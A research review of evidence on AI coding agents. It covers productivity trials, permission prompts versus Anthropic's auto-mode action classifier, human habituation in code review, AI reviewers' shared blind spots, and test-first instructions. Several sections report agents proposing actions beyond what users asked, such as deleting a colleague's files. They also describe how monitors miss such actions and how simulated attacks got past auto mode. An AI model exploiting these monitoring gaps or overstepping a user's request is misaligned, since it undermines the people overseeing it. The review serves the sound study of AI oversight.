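The choice of measure may also explain part of the disagreement with Borg's experiment. Total complexity rises as a program grows, but CodeHealth is an average, so it can improve even as the program gets much bigger. One of Borg's participants used AI to add 10,788 lines to a website of about 2,500 lines. Most of these were comments, tests and a large styling library, and the result had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase. Whether the additions improved the project depends on whether the next developer has to read them all. Borg's experiment also lasted hours, whereas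 He and colleagues followed projects for months, which gives small problems time to build up.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, again assigning tasks at random, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February 2026, cover more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR warned that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the returning developers' apparent reversal of the first trial's result is uncertain.

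Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

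Random assignment cannot correct for developers withholding tasks, because it only balances the tasks they submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of the five that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining seven would be only 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the real speed-up.

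Agents had also made the time spent on a task harder to define. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task has taken 20 minutes of attention or 60 minutes by the clock. If the same task would take 45 minutes by hand, the agent has saved more than half the time or added a third, depending on which figure the developer records.

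METR's published data don't include the tasks that developers never submitted, but they give some idea of how much those tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across all tasks. The saving was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. If that pattern is real, the developers had some idea of where AI would help, and withholding those tasks would hide part of the benefit. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

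Other researchers have had similar trouble. In a pilot for the Gemini study, one participant quit after learning that the work had to be done without AI, so Jost and colleagues hid the purpose of the main study from participants. Seven people in the group without AI still used it, and 34 of the 47 whose code worked said they would have liked AI's help. Borg and colleagues let people keep their preferred way of working in the first phase instead of randomising them, partly to avoid such rule-breaking. In the Cursor study, developers on the comparison projects may have used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving any trace. That study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

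METR has considered several other designs. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop developers from choosing which tasks to risk having to do without AI, but more people would probably refuse to take part, and the study would need more participants. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade people to go without AI for a while. METR has also studied 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's Claude Code sessions to see whether they could be used to put an upper limit on the time saved. This method requires no control group, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand.

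Experiments on agents working alone avoid the problem of participants quitting in protest. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), for example, compares 400 web applications that agents built with either security-focused or neutral instructions. This approach suits safeguards that act on the agent, such as instruction files, but it cannot show how a tired developer responds to the fiftieth permission prompt.

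In a trial of permission prompts, developers might instead be reluctant to work with the prompts. Those used to working without them may refuse to turn them back on, or may withhold the tasks that would trigger the most interruptions. Those tasks are likely to include the riskiest commands, so the trial could underestimate both how much the prompts annoy people and how much harm they prevent.

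## Human approval and review of coding agents, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent that can run commands can also delete things, and the usual protection has been to ask a person first. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineers describe two alternatives that users already had. A sandbox is safer, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and it stops isolating the agent once a task needs the network. Turning off all checks takes no effort but gives no protection. Permission prompts are a compromise that needs no setup and leaves the decision to the person who knows what the request meant.

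Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research that gives reason to doubt people would read approval prompts. In research on security warnings, people gave a message less attention the more often they saw it. In studies of Android phones, users gave permission requests limited attention and often misunderstood them.

According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by June 2026 that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

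Developers who do see prompts often approve them without studying them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without a close look. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions this way, so prompts may get the least attention from the developers whose agents have the most freedom.

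Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's best evidence for the change was its study of 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

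Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the tester blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. The research on security warnings supports it, and auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Some of the fall could also reflect differences between testers, because each tester saw only one planted command and the two rates therefore come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

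### Using both checks

In this study, keeping human approval alongside auto mode would have helped very little. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so using both checks would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about the same share of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 16. They caught 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%, so the shortfall is probably not due to chance. The commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot, which is a correlated failure like those of Knight and Leveson's programs.

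The correlation matters little here, though, because even if the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both checks instead of 110. Human review adds little mainly because people catch few of the commands. To catch those six commands, people would have had to answer a prompt for every action that auto mode allowed, which would bring back the long run of routine prompts that auto mode was supposed to remove.

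A team could instead ask a person only about the actions that auto mode blocks. This would correct false alarms but could not reduce misses, because the person would never see the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed. Or the team could require approval for a short list of serious actions, such as any change to a production database, whatever auto mode decides. This is close to Anthropic's advice on high-stakes infrastructure. Requiring approval would work only if people read rare, serious prompts more carefully than frequent, trivial ones.

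Some evidence suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players who knew they were looking for threats caught about two thirds of them.

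More than a third of the actions in both settings were bad, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The tasks also differed, so the frequency of bad actions may not explain the whole gap. But the 13.6% figure applies to people who meet a rare danger among harmless requests, which is also the normal situation in real work, and it is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

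Another part of Yan's experiment gives less support for asking people less often. One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but the group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval from 8 to 32). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the prompts came. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Fewer prompts did not make these people more careful, though eleven prompts in a simulated day may still be too many to test the idea properly.

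### False alarms and a vendor's own test

Anthropic did not report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands in the same sessions, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in the tester study. This omission matters because in the browser game, about 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

When Anthropic's engineers ran an early version of auto mode on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. They had accepted more missed dangerous actions in exchange for fewer false alarms. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones from real sessions. Adding the slower reasoning pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

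Even if a check wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be false alarms, because dangerous actions are rare. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a check that caught 89% of them would stop about nine, along with about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

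The testers' false alarm rate is unknown but was probably low. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of real prompts, and some of those rejections must be correct. The missing comparison would therefore be unlikely to overturn the result.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, which calls for some suspicion because studies of software cost estimation tended to favour the researchers' own models. But a research vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and bias seems unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The choice of commands is a bigger concern. A model trained to recognise danger should catch "clearly dangerous" commands most easily, so the study is better evidence that tired people miss obvious dangers than that auto mode catches 89% of the dangers in real work.

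### Flagged sessions from real use

In a separate comparison of flagged sessions, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because the sessions were not assigned at random. The flag rates are also unknown, and people may do their riskiest work with manual approval. The comparison has three other problems.

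A model graded how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. If the grading model makes some of the same errors as the model that runs auto mode, it would miss some of the actions that auto mode wrongly allowed, making auto mode look safer than it is. Grading a sample by hand would help show how serious this problem is.

Many users had also written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt in manual approval mode, so a person may never have seen some of the harmful actions in manual sessions. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. The comparison is fair for a company deciding which setting to use, because it reflects how people configure the tool. It is weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

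Session length may bias the result in the other direction. Auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do something harmful in one session. Counting harmful actions per thousand actions, rather than sessions with at least one harmful action, would remove this problem.

### Why auto mode's miss rate ranges from 11% to 81%

Auto mode's miss rate was 11% in the tester study and 17% in Anthropic's earlier test on real actions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a rate of 81% in a test using 128 requests they wrote for routine operations work, with clear goals but unclear limits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later ran the same requests on a newer version of auto mode.

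| Test | Published | Actions tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous | 11% |
| Real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | By April 2026 | 52 dangerous | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, Ji and colleagues | April 2026 | 253, acceptable and not | 81% |
| Ambiguous requests, Yang and colleagues | November 2026 | 24 out of scope | 54% |

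Most of the difference comes from what auto mode has to judge in each test. One request in the benchmark is to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own. When the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, the checking model approved. Judging a clearly dangerous command doesn't require working out what the user meant.

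Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code and two other agents and recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. For 132 of them, the broken rule did not appear in the request or in anything the agent had read, so the checking model was marked down for failing to apply a rule it had not been given. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%.

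The 81% is still meaningful because real requests are often vague. Anthropic's engineers found a similar weakness in their own 52 cases. In most of the misses they examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" their work may not mean that it can delete anything permanently.

This is also where a human has the best chance of outperforming auto mode. The user who asked for the deletion knows whose files they meant, while the model has to infer it. The tester study does not measure how often people catch such mistakes, because its commands were obviously dangerous. Yan's participants faced a more similar problem and blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond a request, but they were working on everyday tasks assigned by the experiment. Some of Anthropic's 52 cases are actions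 that an employee refused, so people do catch at least a few.

The tests also differ in how much of the system they cover. Fixed rules in auto mode allow some actions without running the checking model, and 37% of the actions in the benchmark fell under those rules. Ji and colleagues' 81% miss rate includes these actions, so it measures the whole system. Among the 160 actions it judged, the model missed 70% of the bad ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

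Newer versions have probably improved, but the benchmark cannot show by how much. Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached the checking model, so their 54% miss rate should be compared with Ji's 70%, not the 81%. They recorded 13 misses out of 24, and the 95% interval, roughly 35% to 72%, includes Ji's 70%. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the model missed 10 in one run and 16 in another. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provides better evidence of improvement. It tested auto mode with simulated attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

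A lower miss rate does not necessarily mean that a stronger model is better at checking actions. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten to one. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the slower reasoning pass, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In another set of tasks, the number of acceptable actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

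Clearer requests reduced out-of-scope proposals more than either change did. Claude Code proposed out-of-scope actions for none of the 32 requests that named their target, but for 38% of those that gave only a range of tickets. When all three agents repeated the benchmark with the rules stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. However, the researchers took those rules from the answer key, and a busy developer will not always think of the right ones in advance.

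### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Habit may weaken human review of finished code, even though reviewers have more time and more to look at than they would with a permission prompt. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub in 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

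The trend is clearer when the reviews are divided into ten equal steps of experience. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first step to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median time between a pull request opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the delay came from longer queues rather than slower reading.

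The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the rise in approval of agents' pull requests was not obviously due to easier work. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, because approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects. The two main remaining explanations are that reviewers had stopped looking carefully or that the agents' code had improved and deserved more approvals.

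Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. However, reviewers comment largely when they want something changed, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues also found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. But many reviewers asked an agent to write the code they review, and they may get better at instructing agents as they gain experience. The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot settle the question, but planting known defects among early and late reviews could.

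Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict with Yu's findings, but both could be right, because a project can review more of its agents' code while reading each change less closely.

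For 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had given the agent the task. It is unclear whether this counts as independent review. If it does, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code does, but if it counts as authors checking their own work, agents' code gets less.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence on review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about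 90% of them.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Human review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

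People did as much careful reviewing as before, but the percentages shifted because there was far more code. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. At the rates in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

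He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers were easier on AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and were just as likely to get a human review. The decline at this company therefore looks more like a result of overload than of the misplaced trust that Yu and colleagues suspect. Some of it was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

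The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, was roughly flat, with a slight fall. One might expect more reverts if human review had been preventing many serious defects. The result is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is also how He and colleagues interpret it, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing got worse.

The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests stays the same. If 20 of every 1,000 pull requests are reverts, a company that goes from 1,000 pull requests to 3,100 will go from 20 reverts to 62, and its customers would encounter about three times as many of these failures. Reverts also capture only the defects that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the change. Developers fix many others with new code, and some security flaws stay hidden for years. People might even notice fewer defects if fewer of them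 read the code.

To look for defects that developers had fixed with new code, He and colleagues checked whether authors opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code in the week after merging a pull request. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to do so after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests. The difference could reflect a greater need for repair in AI-written code, but developers who use AI heavily also open more pull requests of every kind, so they would open more bug fixes even if their code were no worse.

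He et al. therefore used new features as a placebo, an outcome that defects in the earlier code should not affect. If defects caused the extra bug fixes, bug fixes should have increased more than new features. After an AI-written pull request, authors were also 4.8 percentage points more likely to open a new feature. The increase for bug fixes was only 0.3 points larger, which could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Over two weeks the difference was 0.6 points (p = 0.63).

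The test makes clever use of limited data, but it is crude. About 45% of all pull requests had a bug fix by the same author within a week, and most of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change. The p-value implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so the test could easily miss a small increase in defects. It also leaves out repairs by colleagues. And if AI-written features tend to arrive in several parts, the placebo would rise even if the author were no busier, which could cancel out a real increase in fixes.

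The placebo test compares AI-written code with other code, and both went through the same reduced review. It doesn't compare code that a person reviewed with code that nobody reviewed. Even a perfect version of the test would therefore show only whether AI-written code needed more fixes, not whether the company lost anything by cutting back on human review.

Reverts may have stayed flat for at least three reasons. The AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people used to catch. Human review may never have prevented many of the failures that lead to reverts, a possibility the reanalysis of Qt leaves open. New models also came out during the period, so the agents may have started writing better code just as people began checking less of it. The company changed its tools, workload and review process together, so its records are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A manager who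 wants to know whether human review can safely be cut would need a non-inferiority trial, which sets in advance how many extra escaped defects would be acceptable.

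## AI reviewers, test-first instructions and instruction files, 2024 to 2026

By April 2026, AI reviewers were checking more pull requests than people at the company that had doubled its output. Teams usually add an AI reviewer because agents write code faster than people can read it. They give agents test-first instructions and instruction files in the hope that the agents will write better code in the first place. Researchers have tested all three practices, but mostly on planted defects and benchmark tasks, not on escaped defects.

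### Reviewing with an AI's comments in hand

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 29 developers, all but one of them professionals. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. Only about 14 of the issues made a program behave wrongly. Most of the others, such as duplicated code, made it harder to maintain. Developers reviewed some programs from scratch, some with a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and some with a list of every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-written. The analysis used 24 reviews of each kind.

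Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues when they started from scratch, and also 50% when they had ChatGPT's review, even though that review already contained 42% of the issues on average. If the developers and ChatGPT had found issues independently, together they would have found about 71%:

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71

ChatGPT may have found mostly issues that developers would have found anyway, or developers may have searched less once they had its review. There is some evidence that they searched less. Developers with ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those without it, and mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged. They added about five issues of their own to each review, whereas developers starting from scratch reported almost eight. The AI-assisted reviews were longer, but much of the extra material was minor.

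The adjusted odds of finding an issue were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review. But with 24 reviews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and the 95% interval runs from about half to twice the odds without ChatGPT's review.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the reviews with the complete list are more relevant to current tools than the 42%. Developers accepted nearly everything on the list, so a better AI reviewer could considerably raise the number of defects found. But they saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code. If people search mainly where the AI has commented, they are also more likely to miss the defects it misses. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments. That would keep the two searches separate, but it wouldn't save the reviewer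 any time.

### Faster decisions on a million pull requests

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. They compared three periods in each project: before AI reviewers, after the arrival of language models that only comment on a change, and after the arrival of agents that can also explore the project and run tools.

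About a fifth of the projects had adopted the early commenting models heavily, and their decisions did not get significantly faster. The rest formed two groups. After agents arrived, decision time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code in one group and from 10.4 to 5.9 in the other. Review quality did not improve in any group.

Dividing review time by the number of lines can exaggerate the gain. A two-day review works out to 10 days per thousand lines for a 200-line change, but only five for a 400-line change. In the two groups that got faster, reviews involving agents were more likely to cover large changes, so size may explain part of the gain. Some of the gain is probably real, because reviews that an agent started were also less likely to last more than two days.

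The finding on quality is much less informative than it sounds because it is based on counts of six "review smells", warning signs in the process such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. One smell is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer switched on for every change meets this definition automatically. In the agent period, this smell accounted for most of the gap between human-only reviews and those involving AI. Another smell, a change that nobody but its author has reviewed, disappears as soon as a bot comments. Neither result shows whether more or fewer defects got through.

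The same research group examined 278,790 review conversations in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. This suggests that many of the AI's suggestions were not worth making, although adoption, like the share of comments that developers mark as resolved, is only a proxy for whether a comment was right. Adopted AI suggestions added more code and complexity than adopted human ones. That could mean the AI's suggestions were worse, but adding a missing safety check also adds code.

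### Plausible but wrong patches

An AI reviewer is most useful when it catches defects that the tests missed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this with patches, or code changes, from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The benchmark counts an issue as solved when a patch passes a set of tests, but many of the "solved" patches fail stronger tests that other researchers wrote later.

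Shen and colleagues selected 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All of them passed the original tests, but the stronger tests and a recheck of the labels indicated that 55 of the patches were wrong. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

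| Reviewer | Miss rate, low effort | Miss rate, medium effort | Miss rate, high effort | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% to 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% to 20% |

At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

A reviewer that misses 45% of wrong patches can still be useful. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six incoming patches is wrong, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% before review to 91% among those it accepts. It would also reject 6% of the correct patches. A team that merged everything Opus approved would nearly halve its share of wrong patches, but about one in eleven merged patches would still be wrong.

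The real miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so approving them may have been correct. Opus itself classified the patches this way, and no person has repeated the classification. All three models missed the fewest patches in the group where the issue clearly required the behaviour, but that group had only six patches.

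Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training, since it could reproduce 67% of their changed lines from the text of the issue alone. It approved 71% of the wrong patches when it relied on its memory of a fix, compared with 46% otherwise, so remembering fixes doesn't appear to have made the test easier. Perhaps it compared the patch with a half-remembered fix instead of checking it, or perhaps those patches were harder to judge.

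Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer in this way, so they had an interest in finding a better result than they reported. They also preregistered the Opus part of the study.

### Related models and shared blind spots

When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, all of its verdicts stayed the same. Running the same reviewer twice would therefore add little. Using a different model for the second review might help more, but only if that model misses different problems.

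An AI reviewer may miss errors in AI-written code because models learn from much of the same text and are likely to share some gaps and misconceptions. Knight and Leveson's students similarly made the same mistakes while working separately. If one model gets a rule wrong when writing code, a similar model may get it wrong when reviewing that code. A reviewer given only the code may also have no way to determine what the code was supposed to do.

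AI-written code is often reviewed by a closely related model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received an AI review. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. This percentage is only a rough measure of how often the writing and reviewing models are related, because one product can use several models and rival products can use the same one.

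Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments to look for blind spots. Each used five short Python functions with one planted bug in each function. Each model reviewed every function five times without a specification of what the code should do.

The first experiment used familiar mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong, and Claude caught the bug in all 25 reviews. In the second, the bugs broke conventions of a particular trade, such as insurance or aircraft maintenance. Claude caught the bug in 19 of 25 reviews. It missed one bug, an interest-rate calculation that used the wrong method, in all five of its reviews. The third experiment tested four review tools on bugs that broke more obscure conventions. The table shows how many times each tool caught the bug in five reviews.

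| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Diagnosis code not allowed in first place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity charge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex come from rival companies, but their results were identical. On the fuel reserves, Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule in every review. Gemini caught this bug every time, so a second model can help. But all four tools missed the diagnosis code bug in all 20 reviews. If their misses had been independent, at the rates in the table, all four would have missed the same bug about 2% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.72), compared with the observed 20%.

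Zietsman used only five bugs, chosen because they were obscure, so these percentages are no guide to ordinary code. The experiments also do not show that related models are more likely than unrelated ones to miss the same defects. To test that, researchers would need to collect defects that several models had produced naturally, then have every model review all of them.

Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples of correct behaviour that a computer can run as tests. They caught all 15 bugs, but this was almost guaranteed because each one targeted a bug Zietsman already knew about. Running such a test is also different from giving a reviewer a specification. There is better evidence from permission checking that stating a rule helps a model. Claude Code missed far fewer out-of-scope actions after Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request.

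### Telling agents to write tests first

Experiments on people found little benefit from writing tests before code, as in test-driven development (TDD), but agents might be different because they do not get bored and can run tests hundreds of times. The blog post *Software Practices from the Scrap Heap?* calls TDD "always hit and miss for humans" but says it "clearly works well for agents". The post gives no data, so its support for TDD is much the same kind that Beck offered in 2002.

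In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tested the idea in March 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model they had compressed to run on consumer hardware. In one condition the model had ordinary instructions, and in another it was also told to follow TDD. In the third, a program first mapped existing tests to the code they covered, and the agent could look up the tests its change might break.

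| | Ordinary instructions | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and list of affected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Previously passing tests that the patches broke | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

TDD instructions alone appeared to increase regressions (failures of tests that used to pass) by more than half, while naming the affected tests cut them by 70%. Alonso and colleagues think the long instructions crowded out information about the code, which matters for a model with limited room for text, and encouraged more ambitious changes.

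However, a few disastrous patches produced most of these differences. With TDD instructions, four patches caused 683 of the 799 broken tests. Without those four, the regression rate would have been about 1.6%. With ordinary instructions, two patches caused 402 of the 562 broken tests, and the rate without them would have been about 1.8%. The typical patch was therefore no worse with TDD instructions. The difference between five disastrous patches and three could easily be chance, and the researchers did no significance tests.

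The agent with the list of affected tests submitted no patch for any of the four tasks behind those 683 failures. Part of its low regression rate may therefore come from submitting nothing rather than from writing safer code, though submitting nothing may be the right choice if the alternative is breaking 352 tests. In a second experiment, with another small model and 25 tasks, neither group's patches broke any tests, so the experiment could not confirm the reduction.

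Alonso and colleagues left stronger models to future work. The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, in which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when they write tests at all. They ran four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and changed the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 for any model, which was not significant, but the amount of computing changed substantially for three of the four.

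Process conformance was a problem here too. The models started or stopped writing tests as instructed on 37% to 93% of tasks. Many of the tests were not really checks, since they printed values more often than they asserted what the values should be. The agents seem to have used them partly to see what the code was doing. GPT-5.2 normally wrote test files for only 2.4% of tasks and still solved 71.8% of them, close to the best model's 74.4%. Chen and colleagues did not vary the order of tests and code, so their study is not a replication of the TDD result. It does suggest that asking strong models for more tests is unlikely to help much, at least on tasks of this kind.

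*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for TDD with agents. In the study, agents built 20 web applications from short descriptions. A separate system turned each description into tests before the agent wrote any code, then tried the finished application in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms. It reported each failure for the agent to repair. With capable enough models, this raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points.

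These are large gains, but the comparison group had none of this testing. The study therefore resembles the industrial case studies of TDD, in which the alternative to TDD was often hardly any testing. In one version of the process, the agent wrote the entire application before any tests ran, and this version usually gave the most improvement for the money. This suggests reliable feedback matters more than working in small steps. A weaker model benefited only after Liang and colleagues replaced its unreliable feedback with feedback from a stronger tester.

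Feedback is least reliable when an agent writes its own tests from a misreading of the task. For example, an agent building the delivery charge function might think that delivery is free only above £50. It would then write a test that expects a £5 charge on an order of exactly £50, followed by code that passes the test. The agent would have followed the test-first procedure correctly, but the customer would still pay too much. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that such tests often mislead agents during debugging, and proposes letting the agent revise both the tests and the code. This helps if the agent notices its mistake, but it also allows the agent to weaken a correct test.

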